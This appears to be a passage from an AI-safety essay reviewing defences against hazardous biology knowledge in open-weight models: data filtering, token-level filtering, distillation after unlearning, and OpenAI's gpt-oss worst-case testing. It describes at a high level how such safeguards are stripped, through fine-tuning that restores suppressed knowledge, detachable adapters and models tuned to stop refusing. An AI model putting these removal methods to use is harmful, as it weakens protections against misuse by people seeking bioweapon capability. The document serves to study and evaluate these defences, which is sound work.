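The team used a language model to extract telltale terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. The filter's first stage flags pretraining documents that contain enough of these terms, and about 92% do not. In the second stage, a small classifier discards the flagged documents it rates as hazardous. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining set.

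The filtered models showed no loss of general ability. On WMDP biology questions without lettered options, they scored about as well as guessing. The team then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations when the unwanted subject comes up.

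Further training on Wikipedia text is a cleaner test of hidden knowledge because it teaches almost nothing about biological threats. It quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. We would expect both results if circuit breaking hides knowledge that the filtered models never acquired.

The protection has limits, though. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the tokens the models were trained on. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of such training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part is getting good training text, since the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They concede that it is not well understood how the effort of collecting such text relates to what a model learns from it. Their models were also fairly weak. The team stopped adding training once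 the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP biology, and none of the models went through chat training.

A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the right scientific abstract but could hardly answer without it. Given the abstracts, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood further training and supplied text together. An adapter could supplement filtering in the same way. Detaching it would restore the model's ability to use such documents, but would not give it knowledge that the base model never had.

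### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents from training data throws away harmless text and misses hazardous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

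A classifier with 224 million parameters marks the medical tokens in the training text. The milder version of this filtering leaves these tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The stricter version replaces them with a placeholder.

The main result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the strict version at 1.8 billion parameters, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. This means an unfiltered model needs only 1/7,000 of the computation to match the strictly filtered model at predicting medical text. The slowdown is roughly the inverse of Roland and colleagues' compute ratio.

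The slowdown, like that ratio, magnifies differences in loss. Suppose loss falls with computation C as C^(−0.1), an exponent chosen only for illustration. A filtered model with a 7,000-fold slowdown would then have about 2.4 times the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same computation, and one with a 30-fold slowdown would have about 1.4 times the loss. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams.

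Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. The strictly filtered model needed 13 times as much as a model suppressed with RMU, the more mildly filtered model 3 times as much, and the document-filtered model 1.5 times as much. Restoring the knowledge doesn't take 7,000 times the effort, because that slowdown was measured over general web text and further training can use medical text alone.

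The 1.5 is surprisingly low next to O'Brien and colleagues' tenfold advantage. The two teams compared filtering against different suppression methods, and Rathi and Radford measured prediction loss while O'Brien and colleagues scored answers about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much text rather than too little, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed text against needless removals. I suspect the strictness of the filter explains much of the gap. When Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of the labels, even small error rates made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier but also reduced general performance.

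They suggest that a company with closed models could offer the filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They find that adding the filtered material back would be reasonably cheap for the developer. The developer loses the convenience of a switch, but the public version doesn't contain the hazardous knowledge. A developer using GRAM or SGTM could similarly publish the network without its hazardous module and keep the complete model on its own servers.

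### Distilling a suppressed model into a new one

If filtering is no longer possible, the developer can use distillation, which trains a second network (the "student") to reproduce the output probabilities of the suppressed one (the "teacher"). A student that starts from random weights inherits none of the teacher's weights and learns only from its outputs.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed why the starting weights matter. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they retrained the bilingual model on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. A randomly initialised student, trained to copy the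 same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

This result counts against definitions of unlearning that compare only outputs, because the bilingual model nearly met that standard and still retained much of its knowledge of Korean.

In practice, the English-only model doesn't exist; if it did, the developer would release it. So Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model and used the result as the teacher. Students distilled from it resisted relearning far better than the teacher did, sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The method needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training text.

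Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. At α = 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the suppressed model. Higher values of α make the student more resistant but require more repair training. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. The method therefore saves much more labeling than computation.

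They also tested the method on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. It consistently slowed the return of the suppressed knowledge, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other robust methods offered a similar trade-off. This test used much less compute, with α = 0.25 and no noise. With these settings, the first step only multiplies every weight by 0.75, which anyone could undo by dividing by 0.75, so any real loss of knowledge has to come from the repair training. That training used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original corpus, and Lee and colleagues expect developers with more resources to do better.

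A base model with a suppression adapter attached should also work as a teacher, because the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs. The developer would then publish the student and withhold the base model and adapter. Nobody seems to have tested this. One risk is that some adapters push the probability of the right answer below chance, so a student that copies those probabilities could learn which answer the teacher suppresses. The gradient-based method that Lee and colleagues tried also lowers the probability of right answers, and distillation still helped, so the leak may be small.

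### What OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 documentation for gpt-oss describes addressing hazardous knowledge through changes to the training data and refusal training, neither of which is a separate suppression adapter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) adds that later training taught the models to refuse harmful requests.

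Halving the biology text had no substantial effect. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without this reduction, did about as well on biology tests once both models had stopped refusing. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a lot of biology from half of a large collection, and the two models presumably differed in other ways too.

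OpenAI then assumed that attackers would break the refusals. Wallace and colleagues made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, simulating an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold in both areas. The decision to release therefore didn't depend on suppression withstanding attacks. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release.

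The models from *Deep Ignorance* are also public. An earlier version of the paper (2025) lists combinations of filtering and circuit breaking as separate models, not as adapters for a shared base. One of the milder filters removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

### Testing a model before release

OpenAI measured how dangerous gpt-oss could become. A developer who wants to claim that knowledge is *gone* needs different tests, because an attacker's training may add knowledge as well as restore it. Four tests would cover most of the question:

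| Test | What a low score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the questions with the adapter off | That detaching it is enough | Whether prompts or training bring the answers out |
| Probe the activations, with controls | That these probes can read the answers on these prompts | Whether the weights hold facts the model doesn't recall |
| Retrain on some facts, test on others | That this training restores the rest | Whether other data or settings would |
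| Retrain a model that never saw the subject in the same way | That the tested model recovers more than one starting from ignorance (if both end level) | Whether the two differ under other training |

The first test takes one benchmark run and is nearly always enough for a separate adapter. A developer with a merged adapter also has to run the other three tests.

The probes need at least two controls: the same probe trained on shuffled labels, and the same probe on a model that never learned the subject. If the real probe scores clearly higher than both, knowledge remains.

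The third test uses Deeb and Roger's split, in which the retraining facts don't help anyone guess the test facts. The fourth puts the result on a scale. Let a be a model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining. The share of the knowledge that survived is then roughly

S = (a_suppressed − a_never) / (a_original − a_never)

If the suppressed model reaches 58%, the original 62%, and the model that never had the knowledge 33%, S is 25/29, or 86%, which is clearly suppression. If the suppressed model reached only 35%, S would be 7%, and the method would come close to removal. Subtracting a_never corrects for both lucky guesses and whatever the retraining itself taught.

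The comparison model is expensive because, for a large model, it requires a second pretraining run. A developer who could afford that might as well release the filtered model. Testing the method on smaller models would be cheaper. The *Deep Ignorance* collection includes models trained with and without the filter, so a researcher could add a suppression adapter to an unfiltered model, merge it, and compare its relearning with that of a filtered model. The result might not carry over to a model a hundred times larger, but it would be better evidence than a WMDP score.

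Testers also need to measure the model's general ability alongside every test, to catch broken models. They must try more than one kind of change to the model, including rounding and pruning its weights, and Casper and colleagues find that no existing framework covers the full range. A developer should therefore publish what the testers tried and how much effort they spent, because they could report that they failed to recover the knowledge after either an afternoon or six months of work.

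### Casual misuse

One objection is that most people never retrain a model, so even weak suppression prevents some harm. This is plainly right for a hosted model and partly right for downloaded weights. For example, a school that runs a chatbot on a released model will probably use it without retraining it, so its pupils will talk to the suppressed version.

Casual users don't have to undo the suppression themselves, because one skilled person can do it once and publish the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find models that break their rules. If the suppression is in a separate adapter, even the person who removes it needs no particular skill.

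A suppression adapter takes little effort to add, so a developer may as well include one for the users who leave it on. But the adapter shouldn't count as a reason to release a model that would be too dangerous without it.

### Knowledge that is available elsewhere

The other objection is that hiding or removing the knowledge is pointless if people can get it from another model or from the internet.

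OpenAI made the first version of this argument for gpt-oss and backed it with measurements. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training that they didn't give the rival models, so their comparison of that version probably overstates what gpt-oss added. For that release, I find the argument fairly convincing.

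The argument that a model adds almost nothing to what is already public doesn't help the case for suppression adapters. If that is true, releasing the model is about equally safe with or without the adapter. The argument no longer applies to a model that contains much more hazardous knowledge than other open models. The comparison also goes out of date quickly, and each release raises the baseline for the next developer.

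The second version, about the internet, is harder to answer because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did so well when given the right abstract. But in that test, the researchers had already found the abstract. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and a model that knows virology may likewise be better at finding and judging the right papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If a model without that knowledge could search just as well, both filtering and suppression would protect much less against anyone with a web connection.
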